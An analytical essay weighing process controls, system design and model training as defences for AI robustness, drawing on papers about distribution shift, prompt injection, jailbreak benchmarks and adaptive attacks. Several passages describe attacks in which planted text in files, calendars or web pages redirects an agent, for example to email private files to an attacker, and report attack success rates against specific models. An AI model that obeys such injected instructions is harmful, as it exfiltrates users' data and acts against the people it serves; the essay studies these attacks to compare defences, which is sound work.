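# Can governance, procurement standards and lifecycle practices substitute for technical robustness fixes in AI?

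## What are robustness, technical fixes and process controls in AI?

An artificial intelligence system that learns from data usually works best on inputs like those its developers used to build and test it. Its performance can fall when the inputs change, when conditions are unusual, or when someone tries to make it fail. Robustness is how well the system keeps working in those circumstances. Engineers have many partial remedies for poor robustness but no complete one, and organisations use AI systems anyway. Some researchers and officials therefore want institutions to manage the weakness through rules on where a system may run, contract terms, human review, monitoring and incident plans. Whether these measures can replace a technical fix depends a good deal on how "robustness" and "technical" are defined.

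### Robustness of what, and to what?

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that anyone who calls a system "robust" has to specify which part of its performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances it must withstand ("robustness to what"). For a filter that selects videos for children, the priority is precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless, and losing some acceptable videos is tolerable. A shop that wants to catch nearly every shoplifter may care more about recall, the share of real cases the system finds, and tolerate false alarms. The same disturbance could therefore make one system unfit for its job but not the other.

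A simple way to measure robustness is to divide performance under disturbance by normal performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out actions through software tools. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% when its tools time out would score 0.75. The paper also tests agents by reordering the fields in the data they read and rewording their instructions. It measures robustness separately from consistency (whether the agent does the same thing twice), predictability (whether it recognises when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad its failures are). It does not cover deliberate attacks, so a high robustness score is not evidence that an agent can resist them.

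Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it processes in use. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of six studies, describes an image classifier that was tested on a new group of older trauma patients. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it found, was robust to the change, staying at about 85%. But its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms among those patients rose from 6 in 100 to 30 in 100. A different model in the same review lost only about one percentage point of accuracy across hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes some loss of this kind as an expected consequence of shifting data.

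Accidental corruption is damage to the input itself. Glare and airborne dust or mist can degrade a car's cameras, and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has raised concerns about how Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, handles these conditions. In the crashes its investigators reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA (2026) was still gathering information from Tesla in July 2026, so the defect was suspected but not established. The missing warning matters as well as the degraded vision, because a rule telling drivers to take over in poor visibility helps less if they rely on the car to alert them.

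AI systems also face deliberate attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that searches a user's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. One malicious file could tell it to read other files and email their contents to the attacker. Unlike glare on a camera, an attacker can study the defence and revise the attack, which is then called an adaptive attack.

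These distinctions change what a tester does, even for very similar products. Tamponi and colleagues compare two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its researchers tested it against six types of deliberate attack. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its researchers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A hospital would learn almost nothing about one hazard from a pass in the test for the other.

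Policy documents often define robustness more broadly. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* defines it as the ability to "withstand or overcome adverse conditions" and calls for mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves. By this definition, an organisation that notices a failure and switches off the system in time has added to robustness, even though the model has not improved. This difference in definition explains part of the disagreement about whether governance can supply robustness. The narrower definition, in which the system itself keeps working, is more useful for comparing measures.

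### Three kinds of measure

An attacker might plant an instruction in a calendar entry that an email assistant reads when asked to "send today's schedule to my boss". The developer could use a model-level fix, which changes the model itself, by training it to ignore commands that appear in calendar data.

Alternatively, the developer could leave the model unchanged and change the software around it. In one design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the assistant must commit to a list of steps before it reads anything untrusted, such as reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. The planted instruction can no longer add a step or change the recipient, but it can still corrupt the text of the email. This system-design safeguard illustrates their larger claim that a system may remain secure even though the model inside it is vulnerable.

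The user's employer could instead require someone to read and approve each email before it goes out. This is a process control, meaning a rule, review, contract term or routine that people and organisations carry out. Lifecycle practices are process controls tied to a stage of a system's life, such as a review before launch or a plan for retiring the system.

Researchers draw these lines differently. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place detectors, which are programs that scan text for signs of an attack, among system-level defences. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) lists them with model-level defences, and *AgentSys* (2026) puts them in a separate layer between model-level robustness and system-level control. Here, a detector outside the main model counts as a system-design safeguard, although it works by guessing. Withholding a permission involves no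 guessing, because an assistant with no means of deleting files cannot delete them, whatever it reads.

The answer to the substitution question depends partly on whether system design counts as technical. If permission limits count as governance, then governance replaces model-level fixes fairly often. Here they count as technical, because engineers build them and they keep working when nobody remembers the procedure. The classification depends on what enforces a limit, regardless of who decided on it. A rule that staff must not connect the assistant to the payroll system is a process control, but withholding payroll credentials from the assistant is a system-design safeguard, even if a committee ordered it.

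Technical fixes and process controls often belong together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends writing an operating procedure for an agent much as one would for a junior employee, listing its permitted tools, its prohibited actions and the points at which it must stop and ask. It also insists that engineers turn the procedure into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, screens inputs and outputs with classifiers, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of successful attacks, and retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on the attacks it has found. The scheduled retraining is a process that produces technical fixes.

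### What a substitute has to match

A short formula makes the comparison more exact:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures not caught × average damage

Each of its parts appears in earlier work. Clymer and colleagues multiply the expected number of attempts at misuse by their chance of success and the damage per success. Rabanser and colleagues, following a classic formulation of risk, multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity. Pan and colleagues do the same and also recommend measuring the fraction of unsafe actions that a control blocks before they have any outside effect. For attacks, "uses" means attempts, and the failure rate is the attack success rate per attempt.

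Suppose an organisation uses a system 10,000 times a year, it fails 1% of the time, reviewers miss a fifth of the failures, and each missed failure costs £500. That makes 100 failures, 20 of them missed, and an expected harm of £10,000 a year. Halving any one of the four numbers reduces the expected harm to £5,000.

| Measure | Kind | Term it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks or on more varied data | Model-level fix | Failure rate |
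| Fixing an agent's plan before it reads untrusted content | System-design safeguard | Failure rate |
| Taking away the power to delete files or move money | System-design safeguard | Average damage |
| Screening outputs with a classifier | System-design safeguard | Share of failures not caught |
| Human approval before an action | Process control | Share of failures not caught |
| Limits on who may use the system, where and for what | Process control | Number of uses, and the failure rate if the limits exclude the harder cases |
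| Suspending suspicious accounts | Process control | Number of attempts |
| Practised incident response | Process control | Average damage |

A process control is a substitute for a technical fix if it gives the same protection without the fix. In the formula, it must reduce the product as much as the fix would. A process control is a complement if it makes the fix more effective or depends on it. For example, human approval usually depends on software that blocks the action until a person approves it. Residual risk is the harm that remains when all the controls are in place.

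Because the terms multiply, lowering one can in principle substitute for lowering another. However, limiting a system's use reduces its benefit as well as its expected harm, and both fall to zero if nobody uses it. The terms also affect one another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. A high failure rate, or a high volume of requests, can therefore raise the share of failures not caught. In that case, a technical fix that reduces the load also improves the review, so the two are complements.

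Layers of checking raise a similar problem. Two checks that each miss 10% of failures will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they both miss the same cases. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence of independence, and cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

An average can also hide the outcome that matters most. A certain loss of £10,000 and a 1% chance of losing £1 million have the same expected value, but a small firm might survive only the first. Pan and colleagues expect most agent failures to be benign and a few to be catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide those rare catastrophic failures. A control that matches a technical fix on average may therefore still be a poor replacement if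 it fails in the worst cases.

### One hundred tries at a 1% attack

Process controls work best when an attacker has to rely on chance. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

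In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) saw something like this accumulation when they sent a small, older open model 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, without changing the wording. Their strictest evaluator counted no successes with one answer per request, but at least one success on half the requests with 100 answers each. One author's informal reading put that share at 42%.

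Two different responses to the 1% attack leave nearly the same chance of at least one success. A developer could improve the model so that each attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time. Over 100 attempts, the chance is then 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. An operator could instead leave the model as it is and close any account after ten attempts, which makes the chance 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

The two results are nearly equal because, when p is small, the chance of at least one success is close to 1 − e^(−pK), which depends only on pK. Cutting either the number of attempts or the success rate by a factor of ten reduces pK from 1 to 0.1. On these assumptions, the rule is a substitute for the fix and is probably cheaper.

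But the limit must be hard to evade. An attacker who opens ten accounts has 100 attempts again, and the chance of success returns to 63%. This is why the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' work combines bans with identity checks, which make new accounts harder to obtain.

### When the same attack works again

Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or for requests that differ in difficulty. Uneven difficulty alone changes the numbers considerably. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who picks a random request for each attempt from one who repeats the same request. The simple formula holds for the first attacker, with p as the average success rate. For the second, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks much more slowly, as a power of the number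 of attempts, because some requests hardly ever work. If the average is still 1% but the rates vary widely between requests (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9), 100 attempts at one request succeed about 22% of the time, and ten attempts about 7%. The ten-attempt rule then cuts the risk by a factor of three, compared with more than six when the rates are equal.

The argument is weaker still if an attack can be repeated. Suppose instead that the success rate is 1% because one of 100 possible wordings works every time and the other 99 never do. With a limit of ten attempts, an attacker who tries a different wording each time still has only a 10% chance of finding the one that works. But once the attacker has found it, every attempt succeeds, so the same limit allows ten successes.

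An attacker can also search for a working wording on systems the operator doesn't control. Suppose ten companies run the same model and each allows ten attempts. The attacker can try all 100 wordings across the ten, is certain to find the one that works, and can then use it on any of them. If the developer had instead improved the model so that only one wording in 1,000 worked, the same 100 attempts would find it 10% of the time. The improvement applies everywhere the model runs, while the limit on attempts covers only one operator's accounts, so the two are no longer equivalent. Once someone finds the wording that works on the improved model, it works every time, so complete protection against it requires removing that weakness or making the harmful action impossible.

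Attacks do carry over in this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which one cluster of 63 nearly identical entries succeeded on 21 of the 41 targeted harmful behaviours, across nine models. The cluster was picked out afterwards, and entrants may have started from the same known techniques, but real attackers can use those techniques too.

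Process controls can still help after the independence assumption fails, by finding and repairing broken defences. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a defence that, once an attacker breaks it, stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices. With one defence and a 1% chance of breaking it per attempt, an attacker should expect about 99 failures before succeeding. If the defender detects 5% of attempts, the chance that all 99 failures go unnoticed is 0.95^99, or about 0.6%, so even quite weak monitoring gives strong protection against a single attacker. Against 100 such attackers, however, the chance that at least one gets through is about 46%. The model also assumes that each attacker must break the defence alone, but once an attack is published, others can reuse it.

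The speed of the developer's response matters most when an attack is shared. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer any question it would otherwise refuse. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold, because the misuse they consider takes a novice weeks or months of work. A developer that responds within one month is therefore in time. They note that a month would be too slow if the attack let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. The developer can respond by hardening the safeguards or restricting access. If it cannfind a technical fix in time, it can only restrict access, which protects people by taking the system away from its users.

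## Why do some researchers treat robustness as an institutional problem?

A developer that restricts access because it has no fix is relying on people to notice the attack, have the authority to act, and act in time. Some researchers think that risky technology, including AI, always becomes trustworthy in this way. Joshua Kroll's *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* (2022) states this view briefly and directly. Kroll, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, points to bridges, aviation and medicine, where confidence comes from a whole programme of management and oversight.

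A smoke detector's alert, for example, is useful only if the building also has an evacuation plan and a way to put the fire out. Sensors on an aircraft engine help only if mechanics read them and respond. Kroll uses "programme" to mean staff, training, oversight and maintenance, all funded for as long as the system is in use. Kroll writes that programs "must be built, not bought," so a buyer can't get one from a vendor.

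The reasoning behind this conclusion, parts of which other authors share, has four steps:

1. Whether an AI system is safe depends on where and how people use it.
2. No test can show that the system has no weaknesses.
3. The system, its users and its surroundings change after release.
4. Assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system will stay acceptably safe, must therefore come from a standing organisation that keeps watching and correcting it.

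The claims about context, testing and change are largely sound, but they show only that an organisation is needed, not that it can replace a technical fix.

### Safety depends on context

Nancy Leveson, in *Safety-III*, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but it is safe only in the desert. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, make the same point with a humanoid robot. In a care home it might work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and being able to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work may matter more.

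In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea to language models. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to get them to open a malicious link or attachment. A model can write a persuasive phishing email from public information about the target. But the email may mention only an urgent deadline and an attachment, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to, so it can't refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, where the attack arrives. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

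This example doesn't show a robustness failure, since the model does what its user asks and does it well. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their essay is mainly about misuse, particularly misuse that doesn't require breaking the model's safeguards. They think the argument also applies to adversarial inputs such as prompt injection, "though less strongly", but they don't analyse that case in full.

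The essay's argument probably applies less strongly to prompt injection, where missing information is less of an obstacle. When a planted calendar entry tells an assistant to forward some files, the assistant receives both the user's request and the planted text, but it has no reliable way to tell which to follow. That is a weakness in the technology, although the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully fix it. Citing the essay as proof that prompt injection is an institutional problem therefore overstates what it shows.

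Software might supply some of the missing context even for misuse. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that classifiers sort a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and release each answer only to users whose verified credentials match its category. The proposal is conceptual. Somebody would still have to verify the credentials, but software would then decide on each request.

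The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the surrounding system or the place of use. O'Keefe objects to blanket statements that rule out either approach. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly asking where anyone can judge whether a use is safe, while O'Keefe is asking where it is useful to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

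A correction to their essay supports O'Keefe's case. They had listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They agreed and withdrew the example, but still thought it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all nude images, because that is much easier to justify than refusing all emails. So a crude model-level fix can be worthwhile even when the model can't distinguish good uses from bad ones.

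How much the model level matters also depends on who runs the model. A company that hosts one can monitor its users, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judging an account by hundreds of requests is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. If someone downloads a model and runs it privately, no host can monitor its use, so the only remaining protections are those the developer trained into the model and any defences the eventual target has. Much like O'Keefe, *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) concludes that developers should combine controls on training data, on the model itself and on the deployed system, because each fails in characteristic ways when used alone.

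### Robustness is a narrower property than safety

The argument weakens further when it moves from safety to robustness. Robustness in the narrow sense, where the system keeps working, is closer to what Leveson calls reliability. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common performance score for models), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) class robustness to altered inputs as a property of a component, which a tester can measure in the model itself. They regard such properties as necessary for responsible design but not enough to make a system safe. Robustness can therefore be largely a model property even if safety is not.

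Context determines how robust a system must be, and to what. McDermid and colleagues ask whether the differences between French and German roads could lead a self-driving car into danger. An engineer would have to check whether the two countries use different signs, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can read them from the same distance. A developer who doesn't know where people will use the car cannot make these checks.

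In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Someone can use a very accurate face-recognition system to persecute a group of people. An AI weather forecast in aviation, on the other hand, can be wrong without endangering anyone, because crews receive real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

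The weather forecast is a good example of substitution. It works because, when the forecast is wrong, instruments measure the actual weather and pilots know how to respond to it. Without those safeguards, the forecast's reliability would matter a great deal.

How much the safeguards around a model have to catch depends partly on how often it is attacked. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety engineering may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours, while evaluations of language models found jailbreaks succeeding tens of percent of the time. They add that whether this gap matters depends on the context of use. Suppose that 10% of attacks succeed against the model. If only one operation in 1,000 were an attack, the other safeguards would have to stop all but one in 100 of the successful ones to reach one failure in a million operations. Good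 procedures might achieve that. But attackers, not the organisation, decide how often they attack, and if every operation were an attack, the safeguards would have to stop all but one in 100,000, which it is hard to imagine human reviewers managing.

### Tests cannot show that weaknesses are absent

Someone can prove that software has an exploitable weakness by exploiting it, but proving that it has none is much harder, and Kroll maintains that there is no technical way to do so. Developers have to argue from the software's design and implementation that it has none, and most also run a programme to find and repair vulnerabilities throughout the product's life.

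Even without an attacker, it takes many trials to show that a failure rate is low. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100, and about three million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. The trials must also resemble real use, and an adaptive attacker will choose inputs differently from the tester.

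But Kroll's claim is too strong if it means that no technical method can rule out any particular failure. An argument from design is itself technical. Engineers sometimes use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Kroll and colleagues accept that such a proof can connect the real program to the specification, but they note that it rests on strong assumptions and doesn't cover how the component interacts with others.

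A simpler method is to leave out the dangerous action, for example by giving an assistant no way to delete files. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an engineer's blog post, gives the extreme case of a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", so the worst it can do is give the wrong answer. The post treats safety as a property of the system rather than of the AI, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would, but limiting what the system can do is still a technical fix.

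Organisations face the same logical limit as testers. Kroll and colleagues point out that a problem is conclusive evidence of failure, but a period without problems doesn't guarantee that there are none. A management programme therefore can't certify that a system has no weaknesses, but it can keep looking for them and repair those it finds. For the software companies in Kroll's example, the repair is normally a patch, which is a technical fix. Finding every vulnerability promptly without being able to patch any of them would leave the software much the same.

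### Systems change after release, and so do organisations

Test results also go out of date. According to Kroll's essay, companies that rank web pages or match advertisements to viewers have teams that watch for changes in content and user behaviour, and may collect and label new data to check that the system still works. McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineers have traditionally focused on the decision to deploy a product and scrutinised later updates less, whereas developers of general-purpose AI models revise them quickly and users can adapt them after release.

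In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, Dobbe (2022) describes how systems tend to drift towards higher risk. Operators depart from the designers' procedures, often for sensible reasons such as lack of time, and safety measures decay when the pressure to cut costs is strong. Dobbe recommends audits, incident investigations and reporting systems to detect the drift before it causes harm. This drift is the strongest argument for a standing organisation, because developers who make a fix before release cannot anticipate how people will work around it.

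Safety organisations can drift as well, however. Kroll and colleagues describe the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank, a standing organisation whose job was to find weaknesses. Its own stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bond portfolio, and the department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

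### System safety puts design before procedure

Much of the institutional argument comes from system safety. Leveson told MIT News that aerospace engineers created this discipline in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles. Its basic concept is the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Practitioners look for hazards across the whole system, including its operators and managers, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed.

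A whole-system approach to safety can still rely more on design than on management. Understanding Society's *System safety* (2018), a blog post that discusses Leveson's work, gives the example of a plant that handles radioactive liquids, which can start a chain reaction if too much comes together. The plant could train and supervise its staff to follow the handling rules, or it could store the liquids in containers that physically cannot come close to one another, which makes an accidental chain reaction virtually impossible.

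System-safety engineers generally prefer designing a hazard out to relying on procedures and training. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, lists ways of dealing with a hazard in order of decreasing effectiveness, starting with choosing a design without the hazard. AcqNotes, a guide to defence purchasing, reproduces the list. An earlier edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, put procedures and training last. According to a presentation on the current edition from the NDIA, a US defence-industry association, no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment allows engineers to record a hazard as eliminated.

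Dobbe's discussion of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 illustrates the choice for AI. Neither the driver nor the car's Autopilot braked for a lorry crossing the road, and US investigators found that the system could not identify the lorry. Dobbe suggests either making the vision system able to detect such predictable scenes or confining it to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. Confining it would substitute for better vision. However, the investigators also found that the car's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's guidance, so a limit stated only in the owner's manual would not be enough.

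Research on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers, offers more support for relying on procedure. Kroll and colleagues cite it as evidence that organisations can sometimes stay safe despite unreliable components if they know the limitations and actively manage them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think this research explains much less than its supporters believe. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately divided the sky into sectors that barely interact and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

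They also quote the original researchers' observation that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". By contrast, Space Shuttle engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank during launch, but they still didn't fully understand the problem, and every attempt to fix it had failed.

Large AI models resemble the Shuttle more than air traffic control, because developers only partly understand why a model behaves as it does. A crew can build a routine around an unreliable component if they know which one it is and under what conditions it fails, but this is much harder when nobody knows which inputs will cause the next failure.

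In *Safety-III*, Leveson credits social and organisational changes with many of the most effective safety improvements in aviation, and regards procedures and policies as things that people engineer, like aircraft. On this view, the useful question is which control removes the hazard most dependably, and it is a mistake to choose between institutions and engineering.

### The developer and the user each know half of what they need

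An institutional solution also has to specify which institution. McDermid and colleagues distinguish upstream safety, the developer's work on a general-purpose model, from downstream safety, the assessment of a particular product in its setting. Upstream teams test what a model can do, pay experts to attack it, and use the results to retrain it or add filters. Downstream engineers trace how faults could combine to cause a hazard. Their controls are "mainly architectural", such as a backup of a different design, and are often combined with procedures.

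The developer usually doesn't know the setting in which a model will be used, and the organisation using it usually can't inspect or retrain it. This limits the organisation's own analysis, which depends on seeing the design. For example, a shipping company that uses one model to plan voyages and another to check the plans may not know that both learned from the same data until they miss the same error. McDermid and colleagues want developers to describe how their models fail in a form that downstream engineers can use, but they present this as a research problem, so for now an organisation that buys AI is managing a component it only partly understands.

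### From necessary to sufficient

Kroll writes that policies, cultures and programmes, rather than safety features, make high-trust systems safe. The smoke-detector example supports a weaker claim, that safety features and policies depend on each other. An alarm is of little use without an evacuation plan, but without an alarm people may learn of the fire too late to follow the plan. Neither makes a fire less likely, which would take something like safer wiring.

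Kroll also thinks that not every set of rules amounts to a programme. The essay criticises three frameworks of the time for concentrating on specific risks and testable outcomes: the draft AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency; the World Economic Forum's guidelines for buying AI; and the European Union's proposed AI rules. Buyers tend to start with a list of things a product must do, but safety does not fit on such a list because it is a judgement about how the whole system performs.

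Kroll illustrates this with software that ranks women's CVs below men's because it has learned from past data that the company promotes fewer women. A contract could require the vendor to correct the ranking, but the company would still promote fewer women. Kroll argues that adding a requirement and a control for each new problem makes the system more complicated and creates an "illusion of control". The essay therefore gives little support to replacing technical fixes with procurement standards, because Kroll distrusts both when people use them piecemeal.

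In the 2026 paper, Kroll and colleagues are equally sceptical of paperwork. Documentation can help when teams use it to work through decisions, but it can also become a ritual that managers mistake for safety. They regard documentation's effect on safety as an empirical question that few researchers have examined, and say much the same about how to make management-system standards work in practice. They also question the value of a security test if leaders routinely launch products that fail it.

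For an organisation to replace technical fixes, it must also have another way to reduce the harm from each serious weakness as much as a repair would. This is sometimes possible, as with the weather forecast and with a driving system confined to suitable roads. It is not possible if the damage happens before anyone can respond, or if the only alternative to a repair is to switch off a service that people depend on.

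Organisations can avoid some of these situations by choosing a different system at the start. Dobbe suggests that for many safety-critical uses it may be logical to avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler models that engineers can analyse. Managers would have to make that decision, but the added safety would come from the simpler design.

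## How far do technical fixes go, and where do they stop?

A technical fix can make a failure less likely, as training usually does, or it can rule a failure out, as withholding a permission does. Most of the progress AI companies report is in making attacks less likely to succeed. An organisation that relies on this progress still has to deal with the attacks that get through, so the work left for process controls depends on how many there are.

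### Training a model to resist attacks

The most direct fix is to train a model on attacks. Developers collect or generate hostile inputs, run the model on them, and adjust it until it responds correctly. Google DeepMind used a program to generate attacks when it prepared Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Its security researchers, quoted by SecurityBrief, said the program produced realistic scenarios containing instructions planted to extract sensitive information. Training on these scenarios taught Gemini to ignore the planted instructions and continue with the user's request.

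A related method teaches a model to rank instructions by source. The developer labels each part of the input as coming from the developer, the user or an outside document, then trains the model on examples in which these sources conflict, rewarding it for obeying the source with more authority. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to email a file, the model should treat that instruction as text to summarise.

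Neither method gives a guarantee, because the model has only learned a tendency from examples. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences on two small open models. On one model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked in 21.7% of test cases on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked in 41.8%. The adaptive tests used 40 cases from a subset already known to be vulnerable, which may explain part of the increase.

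He and colleagues think the defences failed because they judged whether text looked like an attack, which an attacker can change by rewording it. The training examples also came from only a handful of templates. In their own method, a simulated attacker is rewarded for finding new kinds of attack instead of repeating one that works, and the model learns to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who succeeds about 3% of the time can still make repeated attempts.

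### Detecting hostile inputs

A detector, often a small language model, scores each document before the agent reads it. If the score passes a threshold, the software withholds the document. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages, many of which contain instructions such as button labels and help text.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, trained a detector on pairs of web pages that were identical except for a prompt injection in one of them. Most of the injections had appeared on live websites. The training penalised the detector for misclassifying either page or for failing to score the attacked page higher than the clean version by a set margin, so it couldn't succeed just by learning which topics or layouts tend to go with attacks. When given the pages' HTML code, the detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages, compared with 14.32%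 for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model given the same task.

They then put the detector in front of a browsing agent that ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This time the detector read pages as Markdown, a plainer text format, and the attacker could revise each attack for up to 64 attempts, using the agent's responses as feedback. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages that carried the original attacks. But within 64 attempts the attacker succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the detector. The gap was wider after eight attempts, at 60.35% with the detector and 78.91% without it, so the detector mostly delayed the attacker.

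The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking, from 97.85% to 91.21%, because it flagged 6.93% of clean pages. If one page in 1,000 carried an attack, that rate would produce more than 70 false alarms for each attack caught, which makes it hard to justify asking a person to review every alarm.

A model that can recognise an attack may also fail to resist it. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models on the same pages, once as detectors and once as agents with a task to do. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the detection test.

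### Progress against known attacks

Products usually combine several methods. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, for example, describes a trained model, detectors and system-level safeguards, which together make attacks harder and more expensive. Such measures have rapidly improved defences against known attacks.

The security company Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people attack AI agents, and builds its test from attacks that worked on many models. In an early version of the test, an attacker who made ten attempts had a 33.6% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In a later version, the chance of success after 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

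Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, reports an attack success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts. The same card gives 4.8% for Opus 5, up from 2.0%, after Gray Swan enlarged the test to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. A buyer can therefore compare models only within one version of the test. In this version, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Rates also varied by task. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding, and never when it called tools directly.

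Even a very low success rate can matter when an attack takes almost no effort to repeat. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, which would mean about one hijacked agent per thousand inboxes. The operator can't limit these attempts by closing the attacker's account, because the attacker doesn't have one.

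Gray Swan ran these tests without Anthropic's special safeguards against prompt injection. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when one program scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, the success rate was 3.7%. The true rate with safeguards could still be as high as about 2.3%, because n trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/n. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

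### When the attacker can revise the attack

A fixed test measures resistance to attacks that people have already found. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind team built a stronger attacker to find out whether this means the problem is solved.

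The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a task for a user, such as booking a tutoring session, while an attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool, such as one that records blood pressure. Sixteen AI agents searched for a successful attack, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 queries per scenario. They switched off all defences outside the model, so the results measure the model alone.

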